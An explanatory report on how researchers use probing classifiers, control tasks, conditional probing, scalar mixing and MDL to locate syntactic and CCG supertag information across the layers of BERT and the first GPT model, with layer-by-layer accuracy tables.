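# Where syntactic information sits in the layers of masked and left-to-right language models

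## Background: the two training objectives, layers, supertags and probes

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words from the words around them. Almost all current language models are transformers, which represent each word as a list of numbers and revise that list in a series of steps called layers. The training text has no grammatical annotation, but the trained model's lists still contain a good deal of information about syntax, which is how words combine into phrases and sentences. Researchers can recover this information more easily from some layers than from others.

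Research on where syntactic information sits has focused on two kinds of model. A masked language model learns to restore words that its trainers have hidden or replaced, using the words on both sides. The standard example is BERT, which a group at Google published in 2018. A left-to-right language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. OpenAI's GPT models work this way, and researchers also call such models causal, autoregressive or decoder models. The task a model learns in training is its training objective. The two kinds of model also differ in other ways, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from not knowing whether a difference between BERT and GPT is due to the objective.

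### Tokens, vectors and layers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or, for rarer words, pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, which splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". For most purposes in this report, a token can be treated as a word.

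Given the sentence "Anna reads the letters", the model first looks up a stored vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and in the first GPT model. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and BERT adds a third that marks which of the input's two segments the token belongs to. The result is layer 0. No token's vector depends on the other tokens yet, so "reads" in second position has the same vector whatever follows it.

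Each layer then does two things. The first is attention, the only step in which information passes between tokens. From each token's current vector the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update "reads", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sentence, divides each result by the square root of the keys' length, and puts the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d for the length of a key, the whole operation is

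softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If "letters" had a weight of 0.6 in the update of "reads", most of the information the verb received at that layer would come from its object. A layer runs several such operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The smaller BERT has twelve heads per layer. Vaswani and colleagues already noticed heads whose weights seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence.

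The second step is a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to its input vector, then rescales the sum. A token's vector at layer 7 is therefore an adjusted version of its vector at layer 6, and each token has its own vector at every layer. In this report, "token vector" means the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer. A twelve-layer model produces thirteen token vectors per token, counting layer 0.

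The attention mask determines which tokens each token can draw on. In a left-to-right model, the mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so that its weight becomes exactly zero. The token "reads" can therefore draw only on "Anna" and itself. Since the mask applies at every layer, no information about "the letters" reaches the vector of "reads". BERT has no such restriction. According to Devlin and colleagues, its architecture is otherwise nearly identical to that of the first GPT model, and they chose the size of the smaller BERT to match that model.

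### One sentence, two objectives

In a left-to-right model the top vector of each token goes through a final step that gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), the paper on the first GPT model, write the objective as the sum, over all positions i, of

log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

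where the u's are tokens and k is the number of preceding tokens that the model can take in. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this sum as large as possible. In the example, the top vector of "Anna" has to predict "reads", that of "reads" has to predict "the", and that of "the" has to predict "letters". Every position gives the model something to learn from.

Simply removing the attention mask would ruin this exercise, because the answer would be in plain view. In a network of several layers each word could also, in the phrase of Devlin and colleagues, indirectly "see itself". Their solution was to damage the input. BERT's original recipe selects 15% of the tokens at random. Of these it replaces 80% with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and it leaves the remaining 10% as they are. The model must then give the original word at each selected position, from the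 top vector of that same position. If the selection falls on "reads", the input is usually "Anna", a mask symbol, "the", "letters", and the vector above the mask symbol has to yield "reads". In the paper's own example, "my dog is hairy" can turn into "my dog is apple", with "hairy" as the answer. (BERT also had a second task, deciding whether one stretch of text really followed another.)

The mixture is used because the mask symbol never occurs when people later use the model, so a model trained only on masked positions would be poorly prepared for ordinary text. Also, because any visible word might be a random substitute, the network has to keep a vector informed by context for every token. Devlin and colleagues tested variants on named-entity recognition. With the model's vectors frozen, the mixture scored 94.9 and pure masking 94.0. When they trained the whole model further on the task,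 the gap shrank to half a point. The frozen result is relevant to the studies of syntax, which also use frozen vectors and normally feed in undamaged sentences.

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compares the two objectives, which differ in two ways. The first is which words are visible. The vector of "reads" can draw only on "Anna reads" in the left-to-right model, but on the whole sentence in the masked model. The second is which word the vector must predict. The column that starts from "reads" must end in a prediction of "the" in the left-to-right model and of "reads" in the masked model. Either difference might make a label that describes the current word harder to recover from the left-to-right model. The label might be unclear without the words to the right, or the upper layers might replace information about the current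 word with information about the next.

The published models also differ in ways unrelated to prediction. The first GPT model learned from 800 million words of books. BERT learned from the same books plus 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and each of its million training steps processed four times as much text as one of GPT's. Devlin and colleagues concluded from further experiments that BERT's two tasks, and the two-sided context they make possible, account for most of its advantage. But they measured that advantage by scores on applied benchmarks after further training, so it remains unclear how much each factor affects where syntactic information sits in the layers.

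### Categories with slashes

The main labels used to look for syntax in this line of work come from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which Mark Steedman developed over many years. CCG puts most of the grammar in the labels of individual words and has only a handful of general rules for combining them, as Clark explains in *Something Old, Something New* (2021), an introduction to the formalism and to twenty years of software for it.

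The few basic categories include S (sentence), N (noun), NP (noun phrase) and PP (prepositional phrase). Slashes combine these into all the other categories. A word of category `X/Y` forms an X by combining with a Y on its right, and a word of category `X\Y` does so with a Y on its left.

An English verb such as "sleeps" needs only a subject, which comes before it, so its category is `S\NP`, meaning that it combines with a noun phrase on its left to form a sentence. A transitive verb such as "reads" must first combine with an object on its right. The resulting phrase, "reads the letters", behaves like "sleeps", so its category is also `S\NP`. The category of "reads" is therefore `(S\NP)/NP`, which takes an NP on the right and gives `S\NP`. The example sentence can now be derived in three steps.

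| Left piece | Right piece | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the: `NP/N` | letters: `N` | the letters: `NP` |
| reads: `(S\NP)/NP` | the letters: `NP` | reads the letters: `S\NP` |
| Anna: `NP` | reads the letters: `S\NP` | Anna reads the letters: `S` |

At each step the matching parts cancel, much as in multiplying fractions. A verb with two objects needs one more slash than a verb with one. *CCGbank* (Hockenmaier and Steedman, 2007) uses the example "I give them money", where "give" has the category `((S\NP)/NP)/NP`. It takes "them" and then "money" on its right, then "I" on its left. Because the slashes show which arguments a word needs on each side, researchers can also score the leftward and rightward parts of a label separately.

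A verb's object is not always where the slash in the verb's category indicates. In "the agreement which the fund reached", Clark shows that "reached" keeps its ordinary category `(S\NP)/NP` although nothing follows it. Two further rules make this possible. The first turns the subject "the fund" from an NP into `S/(S\NP)`, a sentence that lacks a verb phrase on its right. The second combines this with the verb, cancelling the verb phrase they share, and yields `S/NP`, a sentence that lacks a noun phrase on its right. The category of "which" requires an `S/NP`. So checking whether a noun phrase comes next is not enough to label "reached" correctly.

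### Supertags and "almost parsing"

The CCG category of a word in a given sentence is its CCG supertag, and supertagging is the task of choosing one for every word. The term "supertag" and the slogan "almost parsing" both come from the title of a paper by Joshi and Srinivas, *Disambiguation of Super Parts of Speech (or Supertags)* (1994). They used tree-adjoining grammar, in which a word's label is a small tree rather than a formula with slashes, but the same reasoning applies to CCG. Bangalore and Joshi, in *Supertagging* (1999), observed that once each word has its correct supertag, the parser need "only" combine them to find the structure of the whole sentence. In their example, "the purchase price includes two ancillary companies", supertagging reduces the number of small trees the parser has to consider from at least seventeen to seven, one per word. In newspaper text, words in their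 grammar had 47 possible supertags on average.

Prepositions show most clearly how much structure a single label can settle. Clark discusses a sentence in which something was "inspired by a carving in the cornice" of a house. Conventional part-of-speech tags give "by" and "in" the same label, since both are prepositions. In CCG, "by" has the supertag `((S\NP)\(S\NP))/NP`, which means it takes a noun phrase on its right and then modifies the verb phrase on its left. "In" has `(NP\NP)/NP` and modifies a noun phrase, the carving. Choosing the supertag for "in" therefore requires deciding whether the carving was in the cornice or the inspiring happened there, a classic parsing problem. Supertags still do not always settle the whole parse. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) say that a sequence of supertags narrows a sentence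 down to a small set of possible parses, which is why they included supertagging among their tests.

The drawback of such informative labels is that there are many of them. The Penn Treebank, a corpus of English newswire with hand-made syntactic trees, has about 50 part-of-speech tags, while the CCG grammar from CCGbank, which covers the same text, has around 1,300 categories. Hockenmaier and Steedman produced CCGbank with an algorithm that translates the Treebank's trees into CCG derivations. The algorithm succeeded for 48,934 of the 49,208 sentences, all from the *Wall Street Journal*. By convention, 39,604 of the translated sentences are used for training, 1,913 for development and 2,407 for the final test.

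The training part alone has 1,286 different supertags, 439 of which occur only once. Researchers usually drop every supertag that occurs fewer than ten times, which leaves 425. Prange, Schneider and Srikumar (2021), in *Supertagging the Long Tail with Tree-Structured Decoding of Complex Categories*, found that the discarded and unseen supertags cover only 0.2% of the words in the test set but appear in nearly 4% of its sentences. Overall accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the common supertags, and it can be high even if a tagger fails completely on rare constructions. The most common words are also the most ambiguous. In the training text, "as" occurs with 130 different supertags and "in" with 79.

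The labels also have flaws. The Treebank does not reliably mark whether a phrase is required by the verb or optional, so the translation relies on rules of thumb. In "He is just passing the buck to young people", Hockenmaier and Steedman treat "passing" as a plain transitive verb, though they note that it should also take the phrase with "to". No tagger should be expected to reproduce all such decisions. The best early system in Clark's survey assigned the right supertag to about 92% of words, making roughly two errors in a sentence of ordinary length. A tagger based on BERT reached 96.2%.

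### Probes

That last tagger comes from fine-tuning all of BERT on supertags, which changes the network. The result shows how useful BERT is as a starting point, but very little about what its layers contained before fine-tuning. Finding that out requires leaving the model unchanged.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a linguistic label from a model's token vectors. To probe layer 5 of BERT for supertags, a researcher runs the training sentences of CCGbank through the model and stores the layer-5 vector of every word. The researcher then trains the probe to predict each word's supertag from its vector, keeping the model's own weights fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on sentences that were not used to train it. Repeating this with a new probe for each of the other layers gives one score per layer, so the layers can be compared.

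Most often the probe is linear, which means that it computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the token vector and W and b are the numbers it learns. With 768 numbers per vector and 425 supertags, W has some 326,000 entries, against 110 million in the smaller BERT. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The practice has hardly changed: *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to language models that check computer code for weaknesses, describes them as typically sitting after each layer.

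Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers for the same classes that the networks were trained to predict. In one fifty-layer network, the probes' error fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% near the top. Syntax need not follow this pattern. Training pushes an image classifier's last layer to make the classes easy to separate with a linear function, while a language model's last layer has to make the right word easy to pick out. Supertags are not part of that task, so the layer where probes predict them best could be anywhere.

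At its simplest, a probe's success means that the token vector contains information about the label in a form that a simple function can read. Liu and colleagues use linear probes because they want to know what is easy to extract. Ease matters because the mere presence of information can be trivial. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the raw computer file of the same picture. The file contains all the information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Likewise, in a model without an attention mask, the layer 0 vectors together already determine the sentence and everything that can be known about its syntax, so later layers cannot add to the total information. A single token's vector can still gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens. When the score for "reads" rises between two layers, either information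 has arrived from "Anna" and "the letters", or information already in the vector has become easier to extract.

A failed probe is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues point out that the information may be missing or may be present in a form too complicated for the probe. Even a very good score has limited meaning, because the probe is a separate classifier that played no part in the model's training. It can show that a vector and a grammatical label are correlated, but not that the model relies on the label's information when it predicts a word. Belinkov (2021) counts this as one of the method's main limitations in the review *Probing Classifiers*.

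## How syntactic information is measured layer by layer

### A separate linear probe for each layer

The most direct method is to train a separate linear probe on each layer. The probes' scores, plotted from the lowest layer to the highest, form a curve called a layer profile.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, trained probes on the layers of RoBERTa, a twelve-layer masked language model with BERT's architecture. Probes for part of speech, with 17 tags, scored 90.8% at layer 0, 97.6% at layer 4 and 96.9% at layer 12. Probes for dependency labels, which name a word's relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object, scored 66.9%, 86.7% and 84.7% at the same layers. Both sets of scores rise steeply at first, stay almost flat for most of the network and fall slightly near the top.

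Some differences between layers in such curves are small enough to arise by chance. The part-of-speech scores of layers 2 to 10, for example, all lie between 97.3% and 97.6%. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained the same probe several times on ELMo, an older recurrent model with two layers above its word embeddings. Layer 1 scored higher with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%), and layer 2 scored higher with another (97.48% against 97.38%).

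A more serious difficulty is that a probe can score well by identifying each word and assigning its usual tag. It must be doing this at layer 0, where it tags 91% of words correctly even though the vectors contain no context. Vectors in the higher layers still contain a good deal of information about word identity, so probes can use the same shortcut there.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a part-of-speech tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Letters" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Such labels have no connection with syntax, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag.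 This is the control task, and it yields a second score:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

On ELMo's layer 1, probes that looked equally good on real tags differed greatly in selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

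The probe with the large hidden layer scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags but more than 20 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorize.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe for part of speech was more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on layer 1 because words are easier to identify there. The same doubt applies to any comparison of masked and left-to-right models. If the upper layers of a left-to-right model replace information about the current word with information about the next, a supertag probe may score lower on those layers only because the current word's identity has been lost.

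Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task removes all ambiguity, since "love" would be either always a noun or always a verb. A lookup table would therefore solve it as well as any other method. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. These are good objections to choosing a probe by its selectivity, but they are weaker against using control tasks only as a warning that two layers may differ in how easily a probe can identify the word.

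Researchers still use the method for that purpose. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tags, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method by assigning random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could have used position as a shortcut.

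### What "information in a layer" can mean

Pimentel and colleagues had a more radical objection to probing. They took the word "information" in its technical sense, as mutual information. If T is the label and R the vector, this is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that no computation on a piece of data can increase its information about something else. This is why BERT's layers cannot add to the sentence's total information about syntax. They do not lose any of it either. Two different sentences practically never produce identical vectors, so one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence.

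Measured by mutual information, the whole sentence's vectors hold the same amount of syntactic information at every layer, and an untrained network would do as well as BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. They also concluded that researchers estimating mutual information should use the most powerful probe they can train, which is the opposite of the usual advice.

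Hewitt and colleagues answer with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and the readable version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, yet only one of them is of any use to a reader without the key. Decryption adds no information in the technical sense, but it does useful work, and so may the layers of a network. To measure that work they use a theory of usable information, which fixes in advance a family V of functions that may do the reading, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty H_V(T | R) is then the lowest average value of −log₂ f(R)[T] that any function f in the family can reach, where f(R)[T] is the probability that f gives to the correct label. Usable information is

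I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is mutual information again. If V contains only linear functions, a layer can raise it. A profile from linear probes therefore shows how much a linear reader can get out of each layer, and another family of readers might produce another curve. (Voita, Sennrich and Titov trained no classifier for their supertag measurements and looked at each token's nearest neighbours instead.)

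A rising profile alone does not show whether information has become more readable or has arrived from other tokens. In a left-to-right model, the data-processing inequality means that the vector of "reads" at any layer can contain no more information about its supertag than the words "Anna reads" do. Even a perfect probe could not determine from that vector whether an object follows, and so whether the supertag is `(S\NP)/NP` or `S\NP`.

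The experiments of Pimentel and colleagues inadvertently support the case for usable information. They trained large, carefully tuned probes on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, which fastText's vectors reduced to 0.39 and BERT's to 0.23. In six of the eleven languages, BERT was no better than fastText, or slightly worse. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its vectors also determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data, which means that even their probes measured what a probe could learn from the available examples. For dependency labels, BERT did better in every language, so part of speech is evidently a weak test of what context adds. The largest gain was in English,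 where BERT left 0.45 of 4.48 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 1.00.

### Conditional probing

Many studies control for word identity by subtracting the layer 0 score from the score of each higher layer. Hewitt and colleagues found that this can give a negative result for a layer that holds syntactic information that layer 0 lacks. Suppose a layer keeps only the part-of-speech information that the word alone leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on that layer would score lower than one on layer 0.

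Their remedy is to give the probe the layer 0 vector in both measurements. If B is that vector, h is the vector under study and [B; h] is the two laid end to end, conditional probing computes

score of [B; h] − score of [B; 0]

where 0 stands for a vector of zeros. The layer then needs to supply only what B lacks, and it gets no credit for repeating what B contains. With scores in bits of usable information, their measurements on RoBERTa yield these gains over layer 0:

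| Label and method | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, plain subtraction | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.044 |
| Part of speech, conditional | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.007 |
| Dependency labels, plain subtraction | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.119 |
| Dependency labels, conditional | 0.873 | 0.784 | 0.089 |

The decline of part-of-speech information in the upper layers almost disappears, because the information that had faded was mainly the identity of the word. For dependency labels, three quarters of the decline remains, so the upper layers do make that contextual information harder to read. Hewitt and colleagues did not test supertags. A supertag also depends heavily on the surrounding words, so it would probably behave more like a dependency label, but this is a guess.

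### Scalar mixing

All the methods so far look at one layer at a time. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, worried that the information about a word might be spread over several layers, and that a probe on any one of them would miss part of it. They trained a single probe on a mixture of all the layers:

h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

Here h₀ to h_L are the word's vectors at each layer, and γ is a number that scales the whole mixture. The weights s₀ to s_L are positive and sum to one because they come from a softmax over one learned number per layer. Each kind of label has its own set of weights, learned together with the probe. Tenney and colleagues take a high weight as evidence that the layer contains more of the relevant information.

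That reading assumes that the vectors of different layers are about equally long. Suppose a model has three layers of vectors, and the probe works best when each contributes equally to the mixture. If all the vectors have length 10, the weights will be 1/3 each. If the vectors of layer 0 have length 1 instead, layer 0 needs ten times the weight of each of the others to contribute equally, and the weights become 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. Layer 0 now seems to dominate, although it still contributes no more than the others. γ cannot correct this, since it scales all layers alike.

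Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found this situation in XLNet, a model trained to predict words in shuffled order. Its layer 0 vectors are far shorter than those in its other layers. An earlier study found a large weight on XLNet's layer 0 and concluded that the model relied heavily on its input embeddings. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the weight may only have compensated for the short vectors. BERT's vectors vary much less in length, though the researchers warn that even small differences could affect the weights. Rescaling all vectors to a common length before mixing removes the distortion.

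Even when the layers' vectors have equal lengths, a low weight does not show that a layer lacks the information. If two layers offer the same information, the probe can weight either more heavily and perform equally well. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) also points out that the weights come entirely from the training data and do not indicate how much a layer matters for unseen sentences.

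For that reason Tenney and colleagues added a measure based on held-out data. They trained one probe on layer 0, the next on layers 0 and 1, the next on layers 0 to 2, and so on, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. In the larger version of BERT, which has 24 layers, the biggest improvements for many tasks came at layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights were concentrated at layers 9 to 20. They suggest that simple cues are enough to classify most examples in the early layers, while hard cases need the later ones. If so, "the layer where syntax is" could reasonably mean either the layer by which the probe labels most words correctly or the layer that is most useful once all layers are available.

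### MDL compression

Fayyaz and colleagues stopped using mixing weights to compare models and adopted Voita and Titov's minimum description length (MDL) method, which scores each layer separately but also takes account of how quickly the probe learns. It measures the fewest bits a sender who has the token vectors and their labels would need to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the vectors. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability one half takes one bit and a label with probability one quarter takes two. Without a probe, each of K possible labels takes log₂ K bits, which is about 8.7 for 425 supertags.

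In the version called online coding, the sender transmits a small first block of labels at the full price. Both sides then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode a further block, and continue to the end of the data. The total cost is

MDL = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ(block i+1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next. Nobody transmits anything in practice. The researcher trains an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data and adds up its losses. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the portion each time. Compression compares the result with the cost of sending all N labels at full price:

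c = N log₂(K) / MDL

A value of 1 means that the vectors did not help. For a hypothetical set of 1,000 labels of 16 kinds, encoding the labels without the vectors takes 4 bits each, or 4,000 bits in all.

| Labels sent | Layer A, bits per label | Layer B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 4 | 4 |
| 101–200 | 2 | 3 |
| 201–400 | 1 | 2 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total bits | 1,100 | 1,400 |
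| Compression | 3.6 | 2.9 |

By the last block, the probes for the two layers are equally accurate, so comparing final accuracy would show no difference between the layers. Layer A scores higher because its probe needed fewer examples to reach that accuracy.

Voita and Titov tested description length on the control task. At ELMo's layer 0, their probe was 96.3% accurate on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, which would suggest that the embeddings encode the random tags better. But the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and only 173,000 for the real ones, which is the right order. Across the ten probe designs they tried, the order was wrong in eight by accuracy and in none by description length. Layer 1 also had the same clear lead over layer 2 in description length with every random seed.

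Compression in MDL probing depends on the number of labels and how unevenly they are distributed. With the 48 dependency labels in the English data of Pimentel and colleagues, a code based only on how common each label is would reach a compression of about 1.25 without using the vectors. Compression values can therefore be compared across layers for the same labels, but not across different label sets. MDL also does not remove the help that a probe gets from word identity. For part of speech in ELMo, layer 1 does better than layer 2 on description length but worse on selectivity, and conditional probing puts layer 1 only slightly ahead, by 0.22 bits to 0.20. Hewitt and colleagues note that conditional probing could be combined with MDL, which would deal with both problems.

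### The centre of gravity

To compare many models or many kinds of label, researchers often reduce a whole profile to one number. The centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's score w:

centre of gravity = (0·w₀ + 1·w₁ + … + L·w_L) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + w_L)

Tenney and colleagues used their mixing weights for w, so the measure has the same vector-length problem. In the three-layer example above, the centre of gravity drops from 1 to 0.25 just because the layer 0 vectors are short. Fayyaz and colleagues replaced the weights with compression.

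In their figures for dependency labels in the smaller BERT, compression rises from 5.99 at layer 0 to a peak of 15.25 at layer 8, then falls to 11.06 at layer 12. The centre of gravity of these thirteen values is 6.5, only half a layer above the 6.0 that a flat profile would give, despite the pronounced peak at layer 8. It stays near the middle because every layer, including layer 0, has a substantial score. Subtracting the layer 0 value from every layer first would give 7.0. Small differences between centres of gravity can therefore reflect large differences between profiles, and two very different profiles can have the same centre, so the centre is best read alongside the full curve.

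### A prompting-based probe of GPT-2

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested how much probing results depend on the method, using the smallest GPT-2, a left-to-right language model with twelve layers. They had the model itself produce the label instead of using an external classifier. To find the part of speech of "brand" in a sentence, they gave GPT-2 the sentence, a separator, the word "brand" again and an end marker. They added one new symbol to the vocabulary for each label and took the symbol with the highest probability of coming next as the answer. Training left GPT-2's own weights fixed and changed only a prefix of artificial tokens placed before the text, 200 of them for part of speech.

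This probe correctly identified 94.3% of the parts of speech, compared with 94.0% for a classifier with hidden layers and 89.6% for a linear one. On a GPT-2 with random weights, its score fell to 13.1%, just above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the two classifiers still reached 47.9% and 38.8%. The prompting probe thus seems to learn very little by itself. Yet it had the lowest selectivity of the three, because it also scored 74.5% on a control task. With random weights, its control accuracy fell to 7.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, so it does not measure the probe alone.

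To locate the information with the prompting probe, they removed 48 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, using training to choose the ones the task needed least. They then calculated the centre of gravity of the remaining heads, which is their average layer. For the classifier with hidden layers, they used mixing weights instead. These gave the same order that Tenney and colleagues had reported for BERT, with part of speech lowest, then constituents (the phrases of a sentence), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) highest. The prompting probe gave a quite different order, with part of speech highest of the five tasks. It also placed both part of speech and constituents in higher layers than the classifier did.

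Prompting alone cannot explain the change. Mixing weights describe which layers' vectors a probe draws on, while surviving heads show where the network moves information that the task needs, and these can be in different layers. When Li and colleagues applied the head count to a linear probe, part of speech was again located above constituents, which suggests that the method of locating the information accounts for some of the shift. The prompt also gives GPT-2 more context. Because "brand" appears again after the complete sentence, the model can use the words that followed it the first time, whereas the attention mask makes those words unavailable to an ordinary probe on "brand".

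The order of tasks is disputed even for BERT. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence that surface, syntactic and semantic knowledge sit in separate layers and found it inconclusive. Their own probe accounts for a token's position, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed as well as the layer.

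## Supertag accuracy by layer in BERT and the first GPT model

In 2019 Liu and colleagues applied the simplest of these methods, a separate linear probe on each layer, to models of both kinds. They tested the first GPT model ("GPT" below), BERT-base and the larger BERT-large, using supertags from CCGbank. They trained every probe with the same settings. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, the probe received only the last piece's vector, so at layer 0 it labeled "flightless" from "less" alone.

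The baseline was a linear probe trained on GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. This probe gave 71.58% of words the right supertag, about as many as one would get by guessing each word's usual supertag.

The table gives probe accuracy in per cent. For BERT-large it shows every second layer, with the layer number in brackets, so that each row compares layers at the same relative depth in the three networks.

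| Layer | BERT-base | GPT | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.45 | 71.58 | 71.06 (0) |
| 1 | 81.67 | 78.08 | 83.30 (2) |
| 2 | 88.43 | 78.19 | 88.51 (4) |
| 3 | 89.77 | 79.53 | 90.91 (6) |
| 4 | 91.41 | 80.95 | 91.56 (8) |
| 5 | 92.22 | 82.03 | 91.71 (10) |
| 6 | 93.14 | 82.38 | 92.82 (12) |
| 7 | 93.51 | 82.61 | 93.85 (14) |
| 8 | 93.67 | 81.43 | 94.28 (16) |
| 9 | 93.51 | 81.73 | 93.76 (18) |
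| 10 | 93.25 | 81.73 | 93.06 (20) |
| 11 | 92.75 | 81.97 | 89.66 (22) |
| 12 | 92.21 | 82.69 | 87.65 (24) |

At layer 0, where the vectors contain no context, all three models score within about half a point of GloVe. Gains above that score come mostly from context.

BERT-base makes most of its gain in accuracy in the first two layers, peaks at layer 8 and then loses a point and a half. BERT-large also peaks two thirds of the way up, at layer 16, but then declines much more steeply. Its error rate more than doubles, from 5.7% at layer 16 to 12.4% at layer 24, and most of the increase comes in the last four layers. GPT's accuracy rises until layer 7, drops by 1.2 points at layer 8, and then recovers to reach its highest value at the top layer.

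The curves differ most in height. GPT gains 11.11 points over its layer 0, exactly half of BERT-base's 22.22, and BERT-base's second layer is more accurate than any layer of GPT. In a sentence of about 23 words, the average for the standard test section of CCGbank, the GloVe probe would make six or seven errors, GPT's best layer four, and BERT-base's best layer one or two. BERT-large's best layer comes close to the 94.7% that Liu and colleagues cite as the record for a dedicated supertagger without pretraining.

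Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, found a curve for BERT-base with the same shape as Liu and colleagues' curve. They trained linear probes with a different procedure, on only the first 150,000 words of the training text. Accuracy was 70.0% at layer 0, 91.9% at layers 7 and 8, and 90.2% at layer 12. Each score is 1.4 to 2.8 points lower than Liu and colleagues reported for the same layer, as expected with less training text.

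Dalvi and colleagues also compared the vectors of neighbouring layers without using any labels. Neighbouring layers were very similar except for the last two, and the researchers guess that the last layer is closely fitted to the training objective. This can explain only part of BERT-base's decline on supertags, which is gradual and begins at layer 9.

### What summary numbers hide

The centres of gravity of these curves reflect almost none of the difference between them. A curve's centre of gravity is the sum of each accuracy times its layer number, divided by the sum of the thirteen accuracies. This is 7,218.21 / 1,166.99, or 6.19, for BERT-base and 6,377.81 / 1,044.90, or 6.10, for GPT. Both are close to the 6.0 of a flat curve because accuracy is above 70% even at layer 0.

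Subtracting the layer 0 score from every layer reverses the order of the centres but leaves them practically equal, at 6.91 for BERT-base and 6.95 for GPT. The measure does not depend on the height of the scores, and the differences in shape happen to cancel. GPT makes a relatively larger jump at layer 1, which lowers its centre, but its maximum is at layer 12, which raises it.

Another way to summarise a curve is to ask what share of the total gain the model has made by a given layer:

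share at layer ℓ = (score at ℓ − score at 0) / (best score − score at 0)

At layer 2, this is 16.98 / 22.22, or 76%, for BERT-base and 6.61 / 11.11, or 59%, for GPT. These figures suggest that BERT makes syntax readable earlier, but at layer 1 GPT is ahead, with 59% to BERT-base's 46%, because GPT improves a lot at layer 1 and hardly at all at layer 2. By layer 5 the two are level.

| Summary | BERT-base | GPT |
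|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 6.19 | 6.10 |
| Centre of gravity after subtracting layer 0 | 6.91 | 6.95 |
| Share of gain by layer 1 | 46% | 59% |
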